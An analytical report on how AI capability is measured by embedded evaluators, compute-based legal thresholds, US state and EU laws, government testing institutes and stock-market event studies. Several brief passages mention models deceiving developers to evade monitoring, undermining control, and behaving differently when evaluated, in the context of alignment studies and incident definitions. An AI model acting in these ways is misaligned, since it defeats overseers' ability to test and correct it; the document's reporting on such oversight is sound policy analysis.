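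| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected evaluations and records | Scoped access covering training, evaluations and internal use |
| Team and length | Six people, continuing | Six weeks | Six people, four months |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Own editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing on internal-only models | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |

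METR has the widest access of the three. Its staff have workspace at Anthropic and can use the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't block their conclusions. That is a protection, but the eleven-week assessment showed how much a company can remove without changing the conclusions.

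Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes narrower terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its working conditions as essential. Such rights place little burden on OpenAI and help readers a lot, for the same reason that METR's table does.

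NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he thinks the assessors are well chosen and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

Neither METR nor Transluce is fully independent of the AI companies. METR takes no payment for its work, but it has accepted model access and tokens from the companies it evaluates (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research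 centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

The last of these objections is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR itself says that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Gyges was writing in September, though, before METR told the public in November that most of its best evidence was missing and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company had said they were below. METR can evidently publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, but it can't insist on a check, as the dropped check on computing showed.

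OpenAI's pilots will help outsiders measure capability less than their access suggests. Apollo and Transluce are both studying alignment, such as whether models deceive their users or undermine attempts to control them, and neither set out to measure how fast the models are improving. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model from early December, but it cannot publish results about such models under its agreement. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the terms.

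## How do regulators measure capability, and why are they late?

Governments can legally require the access that METR and Transluce have to negotiate. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand access to a model and test it. Government testers in the United States and Britain still need the developer's consent. Before testing anything, a regulator has to decide which models and companies its rules cover. Lawmakers have mostly based that decision on quantities that are easier to check than capability.

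### Counting operations

The best known of these quantities is the amount of computation used to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is that this equals six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵.

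Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model creates and report serious incidents. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Commission can also classify a model by evaluating it or by its own decision. He expected the threshold to matter most, because it gives a clear cutoff to an office with few staff. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ and have no other way to classify a model, so a model trained with less computation is not legally a frontier model in those states, however capable it is.

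Training compute was a fair proxy for capability for several years. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fell predictably as developers added computation and data, so the size of a training run gave a rough forecast of what the model could do. Large runs also needed chips and electricity that only a few companies could afford and that governments could track.

By January 2025, Caputo thought this link was weakening. Leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their largest training runs and were turning to reasoning models. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which also suggests that the link is weakening, though compute may still account for much of the progress.

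None of these thresholds include the operations a model performs while answering a question. Models can do better with more tokens, so two customers with the same model but different budgets may have access to very different capabilities.

Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods cut that requirement to a third every year. After one year, a developer can produce the ability with 10²⁶ operations, and the state laws no longer cover a model trained that way. After a little more than three years, the requirement falls below the EU's threshold too.

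Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, can produce the same result much sooner. Illinois counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which sensibly includes the extra training that reasoning models get. But its definition does not mention the computation that went into the larger "teacher" model.

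A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as the industry grows. Caputo notes that GPT-4, released in 2023, already met the EU's criteria. The same threshold can cover a model that is years behind the frontier and miss one close to it that was trained with less compute.

The case for keeping compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before a model exists, whereas benchmarks require a trained model. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, needs about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and 290 days to reach 10²⁶. The developer can calculate this when it plans the run, and a regulator can compare the plan with the developer's chips and electricity use. The EU Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing its compute threshold or learning that they will.

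For this purpose, the threshold only needs to identify which developers a regulator should question further. The EU's version is better designed than the American ones because the Commission can still classify a capable model that falls below it.

### Three state laws

The state laws add a revenue threshold, applying their heaviest duties only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies the cost, but it also exempts a laboratory that has a powerful internal model and nothing on sale. The threshold also takes effect late. A developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028, and Illinois gives it another 90 days before the audit duty begins.

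Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
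| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, large developers |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

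The laws resemble each other because New York and Illinois largely followed California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's. New York also let its financial regulator write detailed rules, which may matter more than the differences in the table.

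Under all three laws, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The developer chooses the framework's capability thresholds and the tests for them. A state can fine the developer for breaking the rules it wrote for itself, but the laws set no capability level at which it must stop. Regulators can therefore learn from the frameworks how a company measures capability, but the model reports give them only summaries of what it found.

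Incident reports record what a model has already done, and the definition of an incident is narrow. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

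The break-in at Hugging Face in July might not have met any of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, so the duty to report would probably have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the conditions specify. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

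Illinois's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This may be the most useful part of the law for measuring progress, because it could tell officials something about a model months before its release, but it has had much less attention than the audits. The Act exempts these summaries from freedom-of-information requests, so investors and the public would still have to wait.

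### Eighteen months in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table shows how much the best models' time horizon would grow between that day and each later step, at the older and newer doubling times.

| Step | Months after signing | Growth if D = 7 months | Growth if D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
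| Law takes effect, 1 January 2027 | 6 | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Audits begin, 1 January 2028 | 18 | 5.9 times | 31 times |
| First state report on possible changes to the law, due by 1 January 2029 | 30 | 19 times | About 300 times |

At the faster rate, the length of task the best model can finish would double five times between the signature and the first audits. If the best model in July 2026 could finish tasks that take a person 16 hours, the best model in January 2028 could finish tasks that take about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. At the older rate, the figure would be 94 hours. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. The last row extrapolates it furthest.

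The audits will not be 31 times out of date, though, because an auditor has to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether its internal controls work, which are questions that apply at any level of capability. The framework itself may become outdated, even though the developer must review it at least once a year. At the faster rate, the horizon grows tenfold between yearly reviews, so a developer could pass its audit while using tests that had become too easy for its models months earlier.

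Some of the delay is also justified, because few people would have been qualified to do the audits if the duty had begun in 2026. The Act requires auditors to have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may lack the expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

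### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes come closest to measuring capability directly. In the US, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the Commerce Department and began as the AI Safety Institute. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April it hired a director but lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

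CAISSI is also moving closer to the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, though others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these has happened as long as the centre publishes nothing.

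Such work can be slow. CAISSI and the company Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025, and their first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could serve good or bad ends, and the best of about 30 frontier models got roughly 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), so the benchmark isn't saturated yet. Models also usually answered questions even after recognising them as potentially dangerous, which an accuracy score would not have shown.

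President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in measuring models' hacking ability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, his executive order of 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests. The NSA's director decides which models perform well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order creates no licence or other mandatory approval.

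The administration finished the details close to the deadline, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. So Washington can design a test quickly when it does not have to pass a law or consult the public. The government may now learn of a new hacking ability weeks before customers and investors do, if the developer cooperates.

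It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since they could otherwise leak into training data or help attackers, but secrecy is harder to defend for the whole system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessors from government-funded research centres that already have secure facilities. This would probably improve the results, but the article concedes that another assessor would take time and resources.

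Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded and has published more openly, as with its results on Mythos Preview, but no law backs it. Caputo noted in January 2025 that the British government had promised a bill on frontier AI for that year, and Britain still has none. The Centre for Future Generations' *Unexpected capabilities* cites the institute's policy of not designating any AI system as "safe", since a model that passes every test may still have abilities that nobody thought to look for. The policy is honest, but it may not help a minister decide whether to allow a release.

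### Why oversight falls behind

Legislation alone can take longer than several generations of models. The Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission could not enforce that chapter until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT about four months after its launch because it could use an existing privacy law. Existing powers are much faster, but in this case they addressed privacy rather than the model's capabilities.

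Even a finished law may be delayed because the people and standards needed to apply it aren't ready. The EU has postponed its rules for many high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Member states were supposed to name a contact point for market supervision by August 2025, but reportedly only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of one by the following March.

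Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the AI Office began enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit. The office has strong formal powers, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained those powers. That is quick for a new regulator, but a request for documents produces the developer's own measurements. Testing a model independently takes more staff, and a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030.

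Money limits the American centre even more. At the prices given earlier, 50 new tasks of 32 hours each would use about a tenth of CAISI's $10 million annual budget, not counting the cost of writing them. At list prices, the whole budget would pay for the AI that about 17 median OpenAI researchers use in a working year. Hiring is also difficult because most US federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, and frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times that.

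Where access is voluntary, government testers depend on developers' goodwill, just as private testers do. The EU's power to demand access should help, but the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". These discussions are a sensible way to learn quickly from people who know the models, but they also let developers continue to shape much of what the regulator sees.

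Regulators have a legal reason to prefer a fixed list of tests, because companies can fairly demand that everyone face the same tests. But such a list soon becomes saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further progress. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports a deeper objection from Elham Tabassi, a measurement expert at the Brookings Institution. Most evaluation methods come from the physical world, where the thing being tested stays the same and doesn't react to the test. Some AI models, however, behave differently when they are being evaluated. NIST, CAISSI's parent standards institute, is still consulting on how to measure the help that AI gives its users and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

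Finally, there is no agreed standard for adequate AI oversight. Bank regulators can check whether a bank's capital meets a required ratio. An AI regulator can count its laws, staff and investigations, but none of these shows whether it would notice a dangerous model in time. Without a standard, a legislature can't easily tell whether 36 evaluators are half of what the job needs or a tenth, and a regulator can't prove that more money would help. One possible standard is a limit on the measurement lag. A government could require its institute to have a usable estimate of each frontier model's hacking ability within, say, 30 days of the model's first wide internal use, and to publish how often it met that deadline.

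### Three accounts of acting too late

This difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology easily while it is young, but can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of how hard it is to foresee harm, he cited a British royal commission of the early twentieth century that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with motor cars.

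To keep technology under control, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistaken, and watching for signs of error. On this view, a regulator should worry less about predicting the next model and more about whether anyone could withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them, so mistakes about open models are the hardest to correct.

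The "pacing problem" is the difference in speed between technology and law. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant gave two causes. Laws assume that technology will stay much as it is, and legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower to adjust. The 10²⁶ threshold is an example of the first cause, and the wait for Illinois's audits is an example of the second. Governments could fix the second cause because they control their own procedures, even if they can't slow down the technology.

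The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early, weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them no time to prepare. This describes the choice in 2026 better than either of the older accounts because it also counts acting too early as a mistake. But it can make waiting look like the cautious scientific option, when much of the missing evidence already exists inside a few companies. Getting access to that evidence would weaken the dilemma with fewer drawbacks than waiting.

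### Rules that depend less on measurement

One remedy is to let rules change without a new law. Under the EU Act, the Commission is supposed to keep the classification rules in line with the technology, and New York's financial regulator can issue new rules. Illinois's version is much weaker because its agency can only recommend changes, which the legislature would still have to pass.

A threshold could update automatically. Suppose the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest known run. If the largest run grew from 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶. This would limit the agency's workload by letting regulators keep concentrating on a handful of developers, but a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would drop out of the rules without having become any safer. Flexible rules also make it harder for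 companies to plan, and they give more power to whoever sets the number.

Some duties don't depend on measuring capability. Illinois protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules would be just as clear for a model ten times as capable. They also seem cheap for companies that already follow similar ones. Latham & Watkins expects that, for more than a year, developers that comply with the California and New York laws will need to spend little extra in Illinois.

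These duties are weak because a regulator often learns of a problem only after someone inside the company has noticed it or the harm has happened. The penalties are also small. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue under these laws, so a developer could treat it as a cost of doing business. The EU's 3% maximum is at least fifteen times larger as a share of revenue.

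A precautionary rule requires developers to show that a model is safe enough before they release it. The cost of such a rule depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. On average, it raises 23.5 alarms, of which 19 are false. If each alarm leads to a delay that costs $1 billion, the delays are worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous model prevents more than about $5.2 billion in harm on average. Harm on that scale is conceivable, since the White House put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion. If the test flags 40% of safe models instead, the harm prevented per dangerous model must exceed about $9.4 billion.

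In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little visible harm, but a similar delay now could keep a useful model from hospitals and from the people who defend computer networks.

A strict version of precaution could also block every frontier model, safe or not, because saturated tests can't provide the upper bound it requires. Evidence from public use, which METR relied on for Claude Opus 4.6, comes only after release. Staged release avoids part of this problem. A small group of partners uses the model first, and the developer must report what they find before selling it more widely. This gives regulators evidence from real use while they can still stop a wider release. But the chosen partners get an advantage over their competitors, and rare dangers may not appear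 until millions of people have access.

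## Do share prices respond to news of what AI can do?

If investors think a new model will hurt a company, they can sell its shares within minutes, without waiting for a law or an official test. The fall in price is evidence of what they believe, but it is noisy because share prices also move every day for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists try to isolate the effect of AI news with an event study, which tests whether prices moved unusually around the dates of a given kind of news.

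### How an event study works

The economist starts by estimating how the share normally behaves. Over about 100 trading days, ending a few weeks before the news, they compare its daily return with the market's and fit a line:

normal return = α + β × market return.

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a window of days.

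Suppose a chip designer's share has an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.2, and an AI developer announces a new model.

| | Market return | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the news | +0.50% | +0.65% | +4.00% | +3.35% |
| Next day | −1.00% | −1.15% | −0.20% | +0.95% |
| Day after that | +0.25% | +0.35% | −0.50% | −0.85% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 3.45%. To judge whether that is unusual, the economist measures how much abnormal returns vary when there is no news. If their standard deviation is 2% a day, it is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, over three days. Chance alone would then produce a move at least this big about one time in three. The t-statistic, the gain divided by the three-day standard deviation, is 1.0, and economists usually look for about 2 before calling a result statistically significant.

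Averaging over many firms reduces the noise. If 20 chip designers gained 3.45% on average and their abnormal returns were independent, the noise in the average would be about 0.8% and the t-statistic 4.5, which is strong evidence of an effect. But shares in one industry tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.3 between the firms' abnormal returns, the noise is 2% and the t-statistic drops to 1.7, which is inconclusive.

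### Why the ChatGPT studies disagree

*Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs* (Kodali and Gao, 2024) studied the shares of 20 leading AI-related companies around three OpenAI releases. The shares returned 3.94% around the launch of ChatGPT, 6.66% around GPT-4 and 4.55% around GPT-4o, with t-statistics between 3.07 and 5.98. *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) found that ChatGPT's launch had no significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft.

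Both results could be right. Terada tested each company separately, and in the example above a gain of nearly 4% in a single share would not stand out from the noise. Gains are also harder to detect in large companies. If ChatGPT added $10 billion to the value of a $2 trillion company, the shares would rise by 0.5%, less than they move on many ordinary days.

Choosing the firms after the event can also produce an apparent gain. A list of leading AI companies made then will tend to include those whose shares have done well, partly because the rise in their shares made them look like leaders. A high t-statistic for 20 AI companies on one date also overstates the evidence if the test treats their returns as independent.

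Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, define an AI-exposed firm differently, by whether its employees do work that generative AI could do. A portfolio of bets on the exposed firms and against the others earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. A two-week window gives investors more time to work out what a product means, but it also lets in more noise. If the noise in a single share is 2% a day, it is about 6.3% over ten trading days.

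In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) rank firms' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices had moved with weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models. Among large American companies, AMD, which makes AI chips, has one of the most negative exposures, and the advertising software company AppLovin has the most positive.

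Across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shares in the most exposed fifth of firms outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by 1.7% between the release and the fifth trading day after it. When Borri and colleagues allowed for features that often go with high returns, such as a company's size and recent gains, the lead shrank to 0.9% and was only marginally significant. The lead shrank because the benchmark changed. If a share rises 5% on a day when the market rises 1% and technology shares rise 4%, its abnormal return is 4% against the market but only 1% against technology shares. The narrower benchmark removes unrelated technology news, but also any part of the AI news that lifted the whole sector.

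When Borri and colleagues started measuring five days before the release, the lead grew to about 3.5%, so some investors seem to have bought early. Björkegren (2025) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that a prediction market on the timing of GPT-5 began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. A study that starts on the official date misses price changes caused by what investors had already worked out or heard.

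A wide window catches such leaks, but frontier models now come out so often that wide windows overlap. Björkegren's main study, of bond yields, uses a window of 15 trading days on either side of each of 47 releases. That makes 1,457 window days in a period with only about 700 trading days, so the average day falls in two windows. He allows for the overlap statistically, but still considers his results for technology shares too noisy to conclude much from.

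### Nvidia's delayed fall

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. Its price was $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for o1-preview (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). DeepSeek had already reported, on 27 December 2024, that the training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. An outside estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $79 million.

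DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, when American markets were closed. They then traded for four days without a crash. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17% and lost roughly $590 billion in market value. This was a week after the R1 release and a month after DeepSeek's V3 report, so an event study with a window of one trading day on either side of the R1 release would have missed the fall.

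The losses were concentrated among companies that supply computing power. An index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1%, while Alphabet fell 4.2% and Meta rose 1.9%. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that AI providers and hardware makers had an average abnormal return of −4.6% from 21 to 28 January.

Zhao also studied 3,474 other American firms, expecting that a cheap model they could run on their own computers would help those most likely to adopt it. Zhao counted a firm as a likely adopter if anyone had mentioned generative AI on its earnings calls in 2023 or 2024. These 733 firms gained 1.2% relative to the others, worth about $200 billion in total, or a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. Tariffs were also much discussed that January, and Donald Trump was inaugurated on the day of the release, so Zhao repeated the test with firms that had talked about tariffs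 and ran a similar one with words about the presidential election. Neither test showed an effect. In China, *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (2025) reports short-term gains across 152 AI-related shares, followed by a longer adjustment.

### Slow reading or new facts?

One explanation is that investors were slow to digest public information. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that machine-learning circles paid attention to R1 immediately, while public attention peaked a week later, on the day of the sell-off. The firms Zhao classes as likely adopters also kept gaining for about a month after 28 January, as one would expect if investors were still working out who would benefit.

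The other explanation is that investors learned something new that week. DeepSeek had reported its costs itself, so a careful investor might have wanted outside analysis before selling Nvidia. Such analyses circulated in the days after the release, along with data on adoption. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store, which was news about demand. Taboga interprets the fall as a response to news about costs. If developers could train and run a frontier model so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

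Later events don't settle whether the fall in Nvidia's shares was reasonable. The shares recovered part of the loss the following day, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that concern faded over the following weeks. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. But a 17% fall is about right if investors saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia had lost half its value, and such a fear can be reasonable even if it doesn't come true.

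The new facts explain why the fall came in late January and not in December, but they don't explain all of the delay, because nothing that came out on 27 January changed the V3 cost figure or R1's test scores. Even counting from R1's release, share prices took a week to reflect a capability that specialists had recognised at once.

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the frontier. Share prices reacted almost immediately, faster than they had the first time. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but different companies lost value.

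| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax, Chinese AI developer | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, Chinese AI developer | Not listed | −35.1% |

Kimi K3 cost nearly as much to use as its American rivals, so it gave investors little reason to expect lower demand for chips. It did give the smaller Chinese developers a strong new competitor. Taboga didn't subtract normal returns and warns that the July window also included earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. A rough adjustment, which assumes that Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the market, gives abnormal returns of about −14% in January 2025 and −1.6% in July 2026, a sharper contrast than in the unadjusted figures.

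### Old code and new agents

AI can also lower the value of companies that sell work an AI agent could do. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examines a case from early 2026, when Anthropic publicised its agents' ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks and insurers still depend on. Cheaper modernisation should benefit the banks at the expense of the consultants they hire to do it.

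Gong compared eight companies that sell such services, including IBM and Accenture, with 16 banks, insurers and payment companies. The benchmark was seven software and cloud companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce. The clearest reaction came around 24 February, but its size depends heavily on the period over which it is measured.

| Window around 24 February 2026 | Service companies | Financial companies |
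|---|---|---|
| That day and the next | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| Adding the day before | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| Three days on either side | −7.6% | −4.8% |

About 5.5 points of the service companies' loss came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the story. Measuring from 24 February would miss that drop and show almost no reaction, so the wider windows are more sensible here.

Under the simple theory, the financial companies should have gained, but in the wider windows they lost. Investors may have worried about the cost and disruption of replacing old systems. The benchmark may also explain the losses, because abnormal returns here are measured against seven software companies that AI agents might themselves help or harm.

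Gong found weaker results with a finer test, which scored each company by how often its official filings mentioned COBOL, mainframes and similar terms. The score did not reliably predict which shares fell. Being a service company was a somewhat better predictor, associated with an extra loss of 2.6 points (t-statistic −1.95, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). Investors seem to have sold a recognisable type of company without distinguishing much between the more and less exposed.

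Even a clear fall in share prices would show only what investors expected to happen. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, points out that share prices can't establish whether customers are replacing paid software with tools they build themselves.

### Why informed investors may not correct the price

If specialists understood R1 on 20 January, some of them could have bet against Nvidia and brought the price down sooner. Investors usually make such bets by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) explains why these bets can be too small to correct a price even when the investor is right.

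Suppose a fund is sure that a share trading at $100 is worth $80, and sells it short. If the price falls to $80 within a month, the fund makes almost $20 a share. If the fall takes two years and borrowing the share costs 5% a year, fees take half of that profit. If the price first climbs to $130, the fund has lost $30 a share on paper and must put up more collateral. Its clients can't tell that the fund is right, so they may withdraw their money when they see the loss. The fund then has to buy the shares back at a loss, which pushes the price up further.

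Betting on AI capability is risky because nobody knows when other investors will come to agree. A fund that correctly foresees a much better model also has to predict who will profit from it. DeepSeek's R1 could have reduced demand for chips by making AI cheaper to run, or raised it by making AI more popular. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew about a hundredfold in the 18 months after R1's release, which suggests that the second effect was strong.

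A fund that wants to bet on an AI developer may have no listed shares to trade. During the Kimi K3 episode, investors could follow OpenAI and Anthropic only through thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges or through listed companies with stakes in the two developers. Shares in those companies are a weak substitute because they also reflect the rest of the business. If a stake in a developer makes up 5% of a company's value and the developer becomes 20% more valuable, the company's shares should rise by 1%. The fund would have to offset everything else that moves those shares, from cloud computing to retail sales. Listing the developer's own shares solves this problem, although newly listed shares are often expensive to borrow for short selling.

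The people who know most about unreleased models work for the developers. Insider-trading law and their employment contracts restrict how they can use that knowledge, so much of the best information may never reach the market through trading.

Such obstacles could explain a result from Borri and colleagues. Even outside the weeks of frontier releases, shares in the most exposed firms outperformed those in the least exposed by 0.34% a week, or nearly 20% a year. If that is a mispricing, investors are passing up a great deal of money. It could also be fair compensation for the risk of holding these shares, or luck in a sample of about two years. Statistical uncertainty alone means the yearly figure could be anywhere from under 2% to about 40%, before trading costs.

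### Measured, or only noticed?

A price reaction shows that investors noticed something and thought it mattered to profits. It would show that they had measured a capability only if larger advances produced larger reactions. Borri and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The lead of the most exposed firms peaked at about 3.5% around frontier developers' releases and about 2% around other developers'. However, frontier developers also get far more press coverage, so attention could produce the same pattern.

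In several of the episodes, investors seem to have responded more to public attention than to evidence of what AI could do. Cybersecurity shares fell on the leak about Claude Mythos Preview, before any test result was public. Around the time of the COBOL news, trading rose almost as much in Gong's benchmark companies as in the service companies. Nvidia's shares fell only when the public noticed R1, after DeepSeek had published the model's scores. These investors weren't necessarily wrong, but those who sold cybersecurity shares could not have known from a leak how large the advance was.

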